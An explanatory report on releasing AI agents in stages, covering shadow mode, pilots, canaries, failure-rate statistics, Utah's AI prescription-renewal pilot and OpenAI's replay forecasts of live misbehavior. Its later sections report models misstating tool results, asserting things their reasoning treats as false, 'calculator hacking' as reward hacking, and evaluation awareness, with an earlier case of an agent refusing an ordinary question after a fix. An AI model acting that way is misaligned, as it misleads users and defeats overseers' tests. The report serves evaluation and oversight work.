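# What staged rollout of AI agents in companies reveals about failures before full scale

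## How companies release AI agents in stages

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new system to a few users, or for a few tasks, before it serves everyone. Software companies have long done this, and many now do it with AI agents. In this report, an agent is an AI system that answers or acts for a company, often using tools such as a refund form or a password reset. Each kind of task the company gives the agent, such as order tracking or account recovery, is called a workflow.

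Releasing an agent in stages may reveal failures that earlier tests missed, or it may only limit how many people those failures reach. Either would be useful, but they justify different decisions. If a small release only limits the damage, a month with no observed failures is not evidence that the agent is ready for more customers.

Companies differ in how many stages they use and what they call them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, lists four: simple simulations, tests in a sealed-off environment, a pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. It argues that testing before deployment cannot support confident assurances by itself, and that a company needs to investigate any mismatch between one stage and the next before going further.

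### A refund agent, stage by stage

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy and, if the policy allows, sends the money back. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has already launched customer-service agents that process refunds, as PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

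In this example, the shop's agent has two faults that nobody knows about. When a customer has paid partly with a gift card, the agent refunds the whole sum to the customer's bank card. It also sometimes refunds an item that the policy excludes if the customer argues with a refusal.

Companies start with **pre-release tests**, which include any test they run before real users depend on the system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines one for an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund. Automatic checks confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation. A second AI model grades the agent's tone, and in tests of this kind another model often plays the customer. Another check looks for the refund in the shop's records, because an agent can report that it has done something when it hasn't.

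No customer can be harmed at this stage, but the engineers see only how the agent handles situations they thought of. If no test order combines a gift card with a bank card, the first fault gets through. The engineers can also run a replay test, in which the new model answers the opening parts of past real conversations, but they are still mostly checking for problems they can already imagine. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, assigns known kinds of failure to tests before release and new ones to monitoring of live use.

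In **shadow mode**, the agent runs on live inputs and the team records its outputs without showing them to customers or carrying them out. The shop's staff still answer every message, and in the evening someone compares the refunds the agent proposed with those the staff paid. This comparison can reveal the gift-card fault if it covers where the money went as well as how much. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow mode for high-risk uses in medicine because it lets a team judge accuracy in real working conditions without risk to patients.

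The agent's tools are awkward in shadow mode. The shop can't let it pay anyone, so engineers must either block the payment step or simulate the payment system's reply. If they block it, they never see what the agent would have done next. If they simulate it, they see how the agent copes with a payment system of their own invention, which may never time out or reject a card. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for agents that work on software projects, therefore separates two steps. A preview of proposed actions shows whether the agent's decisions are sensible. To learn whether the actions themselves work, the team lets the agent carry them out on a stand-in for the live system. (GitHub calls that second step "shadow evaluation", which is confusing, because there the agent really does write data.)

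Shadow mode also never shows how customers react to the agent's answers, because they see only the human's replies. The agent may propose a refusal, but no angry customer argues with it, so the shop's second fault stays hidden however long the shadow run lasts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) treats the general problem mathematically. People change what they ask after they see what a model says, so giving two models the same fixed messages measures something different from letting each one talk to its own users.

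In the **limited releases** that follow, only some real users or cases get the new system. The shop begins with a **staff pilot**, in which its support workers see each refund the agent drafts and approve or correct it. Practitioners told Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, that companies often start with their own employees because mistakes do less harm there and someone is on hand to catch them. Of the deployed agents in the paper's survey, 52% mainly served employees.

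In the pilot, the shop observes how often its staff disagree with the agent, which can be very informative. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent at the company T-Tech whose proposals went to staff for approval. Staff accepted about 87% of its proposed clicks on the screen but only 51% of its proposed messages to customers. Not every rejection means the agent made an error, since 37% of them came down to personal preference or optional steps. Customers can still suffer when a tired worker approves a bad draft. The pilot also doesn't show the shop how the agent treats a customer who wants money when no staff member reviews its replies.

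In a **canary release**, a company sends a small share of traffic to the new version, compares it with the old one, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. Google recommends the method because test environments never quite match the real one, so some defects appear only under real traffic, and a canary limits how many requests they affect.

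The shop needs a **gate** here, which is a condition the agent must meet before the release widens. It also needs a plan for **rollback**, which means withdrawing the system or returning it to an earlier version. AWS's guidance, *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, advises companies to set explicit limits on errors such as invented facts, and to automate and rehearse the rollback, because an untested procedure may fail when it is needed.

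In the canary, real customers bear the risk, and because they argue with the agent, the second fault can appear for the first time. Whether the shop notices depends on what it measures. A fault that affects one refund in several thousand may not occur at all in a week when the new version handles 5% of traffic. Comparing the new version with the old one can also mislead. Li gives an invented example in which a better model writes such good routine emails that users bring it harder ones. It does at least as well as the other model on both easy and hard requests, but its overall success rate is lower, 81% against 87%, because more of its requests are hard.

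**Widening by workflow** is the next step. The shop might let the agent refund late deliveries first, then damaged goods, and leave disputed returns to people. T-Tech similarly divided its traffic by type of issue, and when warning measures tripped for one type, it switched off automation for that type alone. Types with few examples stayed under human approval. Separating the types shows a company where a problem lies, but Borovkov and colleagues warn that as automation reaches rarer situations, it can get worse in ways that barely show in overall figures.

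With **full release**, everyone is exposed to the agent, and the company relies on monitoring and complaints. Complaints are a poor way to detect this agent's mistakes. According to Anthropic, user feedback is sparse and leans toward severe problems. A customer who gets a refund against policy also has no reason to complain, so the shop's accountants may be the first to notice.

### Why an agent is not like ordinary software

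Engineers designed canary releases for programs that mostly behave the same way each time they run. An agent's output varies between runs, so one success is weak evidence that it will succeed again. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds at a task three times in four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. In simulated customer-service work, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

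A wrong answer also produces no error message. For an ordinary web service, Google recommends watching error codes and response times. Our furniture shop's misdirected refund would pass both checks, because the payment goes through promptly, but to the wrong place. Someone has to check the content, which is slow. Pan and colleagues found that most agents run without any fast automatic signal of error. One team, whose agent helps clinics get treatments approved by insurers, learns of mistakes only later, through consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals.

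The model underneath the agent usually belongs to another company. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change models, safety rules and hardware while the address stays the same, so the shop's agent can behave differently even when the shop has changed nothing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending the same tiny request every hour to 189 model services and tracking the probabilities of the first piece of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 likely changes across 29 of the services. They couldn't tell from this whether a change did any harm, or whether it was in the model or the hardware. Still, a pilot in March may have tested a slightly different agent from the one in use in June.

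A company's own small edits to an agent's instructions can also make it perform worse. When Commey added some general good-practice rules to the instructions of one small model, its score on a test of answering from supplied documents fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. A company that made an edit like that halfway through a rollout would need to go back a stage.

### How supervision in a pilot can hide faults

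Pilots usually get more human attention than the company plans to provide later. Reid and colleagues note that this can hide problems that emerge only when people are less involved. They were discussing several agents working together, but the same reasoning applies to a single agent.

In the staff pilot, a support worker sees a draft refund on a split payment, corrects the destination in a few seconds and approves it. She does this eleven times in a month and tells nobody. The pilot ends with no misdirected refunds, but only because she corrected the agent's mistakes. The shop then removes her from the process. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable without that person. Much of what companies know about their agents also comes from using them with human oversight.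 In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% relied mainly on people to judge the output, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

Supervision doesn't have to mask failures, however. If a company logs workers' corrections, supervision becomes its best way to detect them, and T-Tech built its whole process on such a log. It also withdrew supervision in steps and measured the effect. In one week-long trial with about 17,000 customers per group, a person had to confirm the end of every session in one group but not in the other. Reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from found no statistically significant difference in correctness. So the final human check wasn't hiding many errors there, at least on average. But T-Tech had automated only low-risk actions, and we can't infer much about split payments from an average. The danger looks greatest where staff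 correct errors without recording them and the company removes those staff all at once.

### Four questions for each failure

One has to ask the same questions about each real case to tell whether a stage revealed a failure or merely contained it.

1. Who noticed? It might be the company's staff, an automatic alarm, a customer, a journalist or a court. If an outsider noticed first, the company's own checks did not do the detecting.
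2. At what stage did they notice?
3. After how long? The detection delay is the time between a failure's first occurrence and the company's learning of it. A canary release limits harm only if this delay is shorter than the wait before the next widening.
4. Could a pre-release test have found it? This one takes judgment, because any failure looks testable afterward. The fair standard is what the company knew, or could cheaply have found out, at the time.

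Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the company, which sells customer-service agents, put its own agent on its help site in the fall of 2024. In the first week, the agent was available to 10% of logged-in users, which produced fewer than 150 conversations, and staff read them. When customers asked for help with "live chat", a Salesforce product, the agent took this as a request for a human. It also recommended a competitor's product to a customer. After the team told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to answer a question about connecting to Microsoft Teams.

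Staff seem to have noticed these faults themselves within weeks, during a limited release. When the chief executive checked in a few weeks after the launch, mistakes had become rare, and he told the team to widen the release faster. The answer to the fourth question is less favorable, because a test built from the company's own product list would probably have caught the "live chat" mistake. The Teams refusal came from a fix that the team could have tried first on a batch of ordinary questions. Real customers supplied the awkward wording, but someone else could have. Salesforce also chose which mistakes to recount, so its account is better evidence that reading transcripts finds faults than that it found most of them.

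## How much use it takes to see a rare failure

Salesforce's staff could learn a lot from fewer than 150 conversations because their agent's early faults were common. If the agent had mishandled only one conversation in 10,000, they would have had about a 1.5% chance of seeing a mishandled one. A company can calculate this chance before deciding how large a canary to run and for how long.

### The chance of meeting a failure once

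Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its conversations, and each conversation is independent of the rest. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the furniture shop has grown into a large retailer with 50,000 conversations a day, and its agent sends a split-payment refund to the wrong place once in every 10,000 conversations. A canary with 1% of the traffic handles 500 conversations a day, or 1,000 in 48 hours. The chance that the fault occurs at least once in those 48 hours is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the canary needs about 30,000 conversations, which takes 60 days.

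| The agent fails once in | Conversations for a 95% chance of one failure | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 | under a day |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 6 days |
| 10,000 | about 30,000 | 60 days |
| 100,000 | about 300,000 | 600 days |

With a full release, the shop would get through 30,000 conversations in about 14 hours. The canary reduces the number of customers harmed after the first one and before the shop finds out, although it takes just as many conversations to meet the fault. Suppose the first customer with a missing refund complains after two weeks. By then, the agent in the canary has handled another 7,000 conversations and misdirected, on average, 0.7 more refunds, compared with 70 more after a full release.

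The calculation so far assumes that somebody recognizes the failure when it occurs. If reviewers recognize only one misdirected refund in five, they will recognize one per 50,000 conversations on average, and the wait for a 95% chance of recognizing at least one grows from 60 days to about 300. By then the canary will probably have misdirected about 15 refunds. The wait is just as long if reviewers recognize every failure they read but read only a fifth of the conversations.

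Rare failures take longer to find in small workflows. If account recovery makes up 1% of the shop's traffic, the canary gets five such conversations a day. A fault that spoils one recovery in 100 takes about 300 of them to find, which is 60 days again. One that spoils a recovery in 10,000 would take more than 16 years. The shop can speed this up by setting the canary's share separately for each workflow. If it sends 20% of account recoveries to the new version, it gets 100 a day and reaches 300 in three days, but this exposes more people who are locked out of their accounts to the risk.

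A replay test avoids the wait, since a company can run 30,000 old conversations through the agent without involving customers. It helps only if those conversations trigger the fault.

### What a clean run rules out

Companies more often want to know how high the agent's failure rate could still be after the canary has handled n conversations without a failure.

Statisticians use the **rule of three** to estimate how high a failure rate could be after a run with no failures. The rule finds the failure rate p at which n conversations would all succeed 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. After 300 conversations without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. After 3,000, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

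The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero, but the shop can't claim anything lower from the clean run alone. If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule also applies to pre-release tests. Commey recommends sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, and notes that the paper's own small sets are "not sized to estimate production reliability". An agent that passes all 200 cases could still have a failure rate of 1.5%, and one that passes all 50 could have a rate of almost 6%. At 50,000 conversations a day, a 1.5% rate means 750 failures. These limits assume that the test cases resemble real traffic.

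### Comparing the new version with the old

Some failures are so common that a company has to compare how often they happen in each version. For example, a retailer's customers complain about its agent all the time, and the retailer wants to know whether they complain more about the new version.

Suppose 2% of conversations with the old version lead to a complaint, and the shop wants to notice if the new one pushes this to 3%. It has to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that if the versions are equally good, the test will report a difference 5% of the time anyway. A power of 80% means that if complaints really have risen to 3%, the test will detect this 80% of the time and miss it the other 20%. The number of conversations needed in each group is then roughly:

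(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets hold the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference the shop hopes to see. The answer is about 3,800 conversations in each group, or eight days of the canary. (If the shop already knows the old version's complaint rate precisely from its other 49,500 daily conversations, about 1,750 in the canary will do.)

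Because the difference is squared, small changes take many conversations to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800 per group. To show that a new version had doubled a failure rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the shop would need about 235,000 per group, or more than 15 months at 500 a day. It makes more sense to investigate each rare, serious failure than to wait for a statistically significant difference.

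### Why checking every day raises false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate holds if the shop looks at the result once, on a date it chose beforehand. In practice, somebody opens the dashboard every morning. If the team rolls back the first time the difference looks significant, each morning adds another chance of rolling back a version that is no worse than the old one, so the overall false-alarm rate rises above 5%.

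The measured gap between two equally good versions moves up and down by chance, and crossing the significance threshold even once causes a false alarm. Ten independent checks at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Daily checks on a growing total aren't independent, since Tuesday's figures include Monday's, so the chance is lower, at about 19% for ten evenly spaced checks and 32% for fifty. Watching several measures also makes a false alarm more likely. With twenty unrelated measures, each tested once at 5%, the chance of at least one is 64%.

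The team can set one date in advance for checking the results, or it can check repeatedly and require stronger evidence each time. If it checks ten times, requiring significance at about the 1% level each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%.

A needless rollback wastes some time. Checking every day whether to widen the rollout seems more dangerous to me, because each check gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

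None of this applies to a failure that is unmistakable when it occurs. A refund to the wrong card is a fault no matter when someone finds it, so the team should check for such failures as often as it can.

### When the arithmetic fails

Live agents break each of the formulas' assumptions, which are that failures occur independently and at a steady rate, that the system stays the same, and that somebody sees failures promptly.

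Failures that cluster in one group of cases are the hardest to notice. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes an automated system that matched records to clients. When two clients had nearly identical details, it sometimes picked the wrong one, fetched that client's profile and applied the risk rules to it correctly. Every step passed its own check. The team took several days to find the fault because it affected only the ambiguous records and left the overall accuracy figures unchanged. Pandey's examples come from unnamed systems and one author's experience, so they don't establish how common this is, but they do show why 30,000 clean conversations can be weak evidence if hardly any of them came from the group at risk.

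Repeat customers cause a milder version of the same problem. If 200 customers hold five conversations each, and whether the fault appears depends entirely on the customer, the shop has 200 independent observations rather than 1,000. A run with no failures then rules out failure rates above 1.5%, instead of 0.3%.

Failures can also cluster in time. In another of Pandey's cases, a service that supplied customer profiles began timing out, and the system kept running with old or missing data. It wrongly approved some requests while its logs recorded no errors. A canary run during a week without timeouts could not have revealed that fault.

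Any change to the system restarts the count of conversations. If the provider updates the model on day 30 of a 60-day canary, the shop will have only 15,000 conversations with the version it is about to release, and its chance of having seen the one-in-10,000 fault falls from 95% to 78%. A repair also restarts the count, because the failure-free conversations before it were with a different version.

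Complaints may arrive long after the conversation, as they did for some of the chatbots that made promises their companies wouldn't honor. Until then, the company counts the failed conversation as one without a failure. Attacks don't come at a steady rate. Attackers may ignore an agent until it controls something worth stealing, as happened with Meta's account-recovery assistant, so no amount of use by honest customers can show how the agent will respond to an attack.

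### Utah's gate for AI prescription renewals

Utah has written a staged rollout into a contract. Doctronic, a health-technology company, has an agent that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. In October 2025 the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company during a pilot, which began in January 2026.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug.

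The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. Physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterward. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The first phase counts 250 patients across the whole program, not 250 renewals in each class of drug. The drug list covers at least nine classes, so checking 250 renewals in each would have meant at least 2,250 cases.

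Before the release, Doctronic had compared its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in a study its founders co-wrote. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%, and the study found no invented clinical facts. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 visits means the rate of invented facts in urgent care is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That limit may not apply to deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another 90 days, which requires different information.

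Suppose that physicians find no dangerous renewal among the first 250 patients. That rules out only rates above about 1.2%. A fault that endangers one patient in 200 would have a 29% chance of staying hidden through the whole phase, and one that endangers one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance. Another 1,000 clean cases in Phase Two would lower the limit to 0.24%, if the system hadn't changed in between.

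The limit is much weaker for any particular drug. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one patient per drug. If ten of the patients take blood thinners and all ten renewals are sound, the physicians have ruled out only failure rates above 26% for blood thinners.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no minimum rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that "consistent safety must be demonstrated" before Phase Two, but it gives no number either. Utah did set thresholds for a second company, Legion, whose agent also handles renewals. According to the Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with that agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

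A numerical gate is better than none because nobody can quietly lower it after seeing the results, but with 250 cases it is imprecise. Legion's agent can pass with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%. An agent with a true rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time.

Doctronic's first results cover five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

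A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. That figure somewhat favors the agent, because the second physician had no chance to overturn the first's approvals, so the second review could only raise the score. Neither 91% nor 97% would pass Legion's gate, if the state counts agreement the same way for both. However, a physician can ask for a lab result without having found a dangerous error. The state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents after about three months and placed the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

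The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase One, so either fewer than 250 patients had gone through it or the state wasn't yet satisfied.

Agreement rates can also hide errors because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the agent had gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, neither the agent nor the reviewer will know, and they will agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a dispensing record lacks laboratory trends, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits, which matter most in long-term illness. It argues that many ordinary renewals rely on equally thin information, and that the drug list already leaves out medicines that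 need routine lab tests. Both points are relevant to whether the agent is worse than current practice, but they don't help a reviewer recognize the error. The pilot's reviewers may therefore miss most errors of this kind, like the shop staff who catch one bad refund in five.

The memorandum also proposed changing the pilot while it was running. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their full health records, and it would ask people on blood thinners about bleeding and recent procedures before each renewal. These precautions look sensible, but cases from before such a change are weaker evidence about the agent after it. The office also notes that nobody knows how the patients who chose to use the system differ from those who didn't. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but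 a count of ordinary renewals can describe only those users.

If reviewers read only 10% of renewals in Phase Three, they would see a dangerous renewal that occurs once in 1,000 only once in every 10,000, and it would take about 30,000 renewals to give them a 95% chance of seeing one. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will also sample 10% of cases in Phase Two, although the agreement calls for reviewing every decision in that phase. With 1,000 patients renewing once each, reviewers would then see only 100 cases, and finding no dangerous renewals among them would rule out only rates above 3%.

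Utah's officials now seem wary of sampling as a safeguard. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law, posted on November 24, that would not count sampling or a check after the patient has received the output as meaningful review. Clinical AI that acts without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

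At least one of the pilot's safety corrections did not depend on counting cases. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several of the drugs. Experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed other drugs but kept flecainide. With 250 patients spread over 190 drugs, the pilot might never have included anyone who took it. A specialist could have objected to it before the first patient signed up, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterward.

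## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior checked against live use

Utah's physicians had a few hundred patients at most to learn from. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has data on far more past use, and its researchers have used it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) then checks those forecasts against live traffic. It probably provides the most direct measurement so far of the gap between tests and real use.

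According to the researchers, conventional tests miss situations that nobody thought of and have two other weaknesses as a guide to live use. Test writers choose difficult or hostile questions on purpose, so the results don't show how often a model fails in live use. A model can also often tell that it is being tested, and may then behave differently.

### The five steps of a replay test

OpenAI calls its replay test Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

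1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply. It sees everything up to that point, including the old model's earlier replies.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each known kind of misbehavior, the researchers fix the instructions for a grading model, count how often the misbehavior occurs in the new replies, and freeze that rate as a forecast.
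5. After the release, they run the same graders on live traffic and compare the rates.

The furniture shop could replay its old refund conversations with the new agent. A replay can start just after a customer disputed the old agent's refusal, so that the new agent has to answer the dispute, which might expose the shop's second fault. But the new agent writes only one reply, so the replay doesn't show what the customer would have said next. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in early experiments and found that they didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. Longer simulations may help more when customers are haggling over money.

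The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. About 700,000 of these come from two weeks of GPT-5.4's live use. For that model, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involve deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies from both the replays and live use, so its errors could affect both sides of the comparison.

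### How close the forecasts came

This table gives six of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
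| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Some of these forecasts are very accurate and others are poor. Over three releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a true rate of 10, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 15 or 6.7.

The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One was a set of deliberately hard prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, that OpenAI already used when deciding on releases. In the 13 cases where the live rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 and the hard prompts in 7.

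Those 13 cases come from three releases. The researchers made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4, which supplied four of the cases. The replay got all four right and the hard prompts got two. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the live rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the replay's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Neither method did much better than chance on the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, where the replay got 8 right and the hard prompts 9.

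The replay had more trouble beating the other method, which was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would do better, meaning they published it and their method of testing it before they saw the results. They scored each forecast by how surprising the actual count was under that forecast. The replay scored better in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, a result at least this favorable to the replay would turn up about two times in three. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 12 of 13 result as 92% but left out this comparison.

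A few common kinds of misbehavior largely determine that average. Excluding untrue facts puts the replay ahead, while excluding false claims about tools instead puts it much further behind. The researchers also found and corrected a copying error that had made the replay look better than it was. They had entered the old rate of untrue facts as 74 instead of 268.

The replay came closer to the live rate than the old rate did for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and for three of the nine that changed less. A company can't tell beforehand which rates will change a lot, and picking out the large changes afterward is a little unfair to the old rate, which always predicts no change. But a prediction of no change can never warn a company of a rise. The replay forecast almost exactly the tripling of false claims about tools, though it entirely missed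 the rise in emotional dependence. A company that sees a steep rise in a replay has good reason to investigate before release, but it shouldn't be nearly as reassured when it sees none.

The timing also matters if a company wants to use these forecasts to decide whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues filed their first set in early March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After improving the replay software, they filed a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The published forecasts are from this second set, so they were blind but came more than six weeks after the release. The first set also beat the old rates in 11 of 20 categories.

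OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, treated an early replay as a sign that very large increases in misbehavior were unlikely. In live use, calculator hacking and false claims about tools both roughly tripled but remained rare, at about 0.04% and 0.2% of replies respectively. Whether the forecast was wrong depends on whether tripling at such low rates counts as a very large increase.

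The rate of misbehavior in live use typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. A company that compares this month's new agent with last month's old one could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the release. This is a good reason to run both versions at the same time, as in a canary release.

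### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI's researchers called this calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do things that score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Someone who believes the model searched the web may trust the answer more than a plain calculation, even though no source supports it.

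It was the only significant new misbehavior that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases, and it appeared when GPT-5.1 was already in public use. The study's first GPT-5.1 conversations date from November 12, 2025, and OpenAI's researchers had described the behavior by the end of December, so detection took at most about seven weeks.

When the researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations, their automated audit detected calculator hacking, and they concluded that it would have done so before the release. Nobody had to anticipate the fault. The old conversations didn't need to contain it either, because ordinary questions were enough to trigger it in the new model. This is an advantage over conventional tests, since few people would have thought to write one for a browser used as a calculator.

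But this is a single success, and the researchers already knew the misbehavior was there. Calculator hacking was also the most common misbehavior they measured in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence that the audit would catch other misbehavior.

The same fault then produced OpenAI's worst forecast. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been too low by a factor of about three. If OpenAI had made release conditional on a forecast rate no higher than GPT-5.2's, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily and then exceeded that limit about threefold in live use.

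To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations people had already had with it. If the replay software reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the rates should have matched the live ones. For most of the worst forecasts, including this one, much of the error remained, so the main cause wasn't that people had asked GPT-5.4 different questions. The researchers suspect that their replay software ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

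OpenAI also ran a replay before releasing GPT-5.5, but according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it then changed the software too much to compare those forecasts fairly with live use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, the company compared one replay with another instead of with live rates, so that any constant error in the software would affect both. It found no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misbehavior. This is only mildly reassuring, because the replay of GPT-5.4 had almost missed calculator hacking. The newer software still misjudged how often GPT-5.5 behaved deceptively, typically by a factor of 1.5, and chance can't explain some of the larger gaps.

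The researchers also audited GPT-5.4's live conversations for new misbehavior and found none. By the rule of three, 700,000 clean conversations would rule out anything more common than about one in 233,000. The researchers set a weaker limit of about one in 35,000 because they assumed the audit would notice a new fault only after it had occurred ten times. A fault at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Even this limit assumes the audit never misses a fault that occurs ten times or more, and the only evidence for that is calculator hacking.

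### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it has already affected the results of tests for misbehavior. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its good results are very weak evidence of how it will behave in live use.

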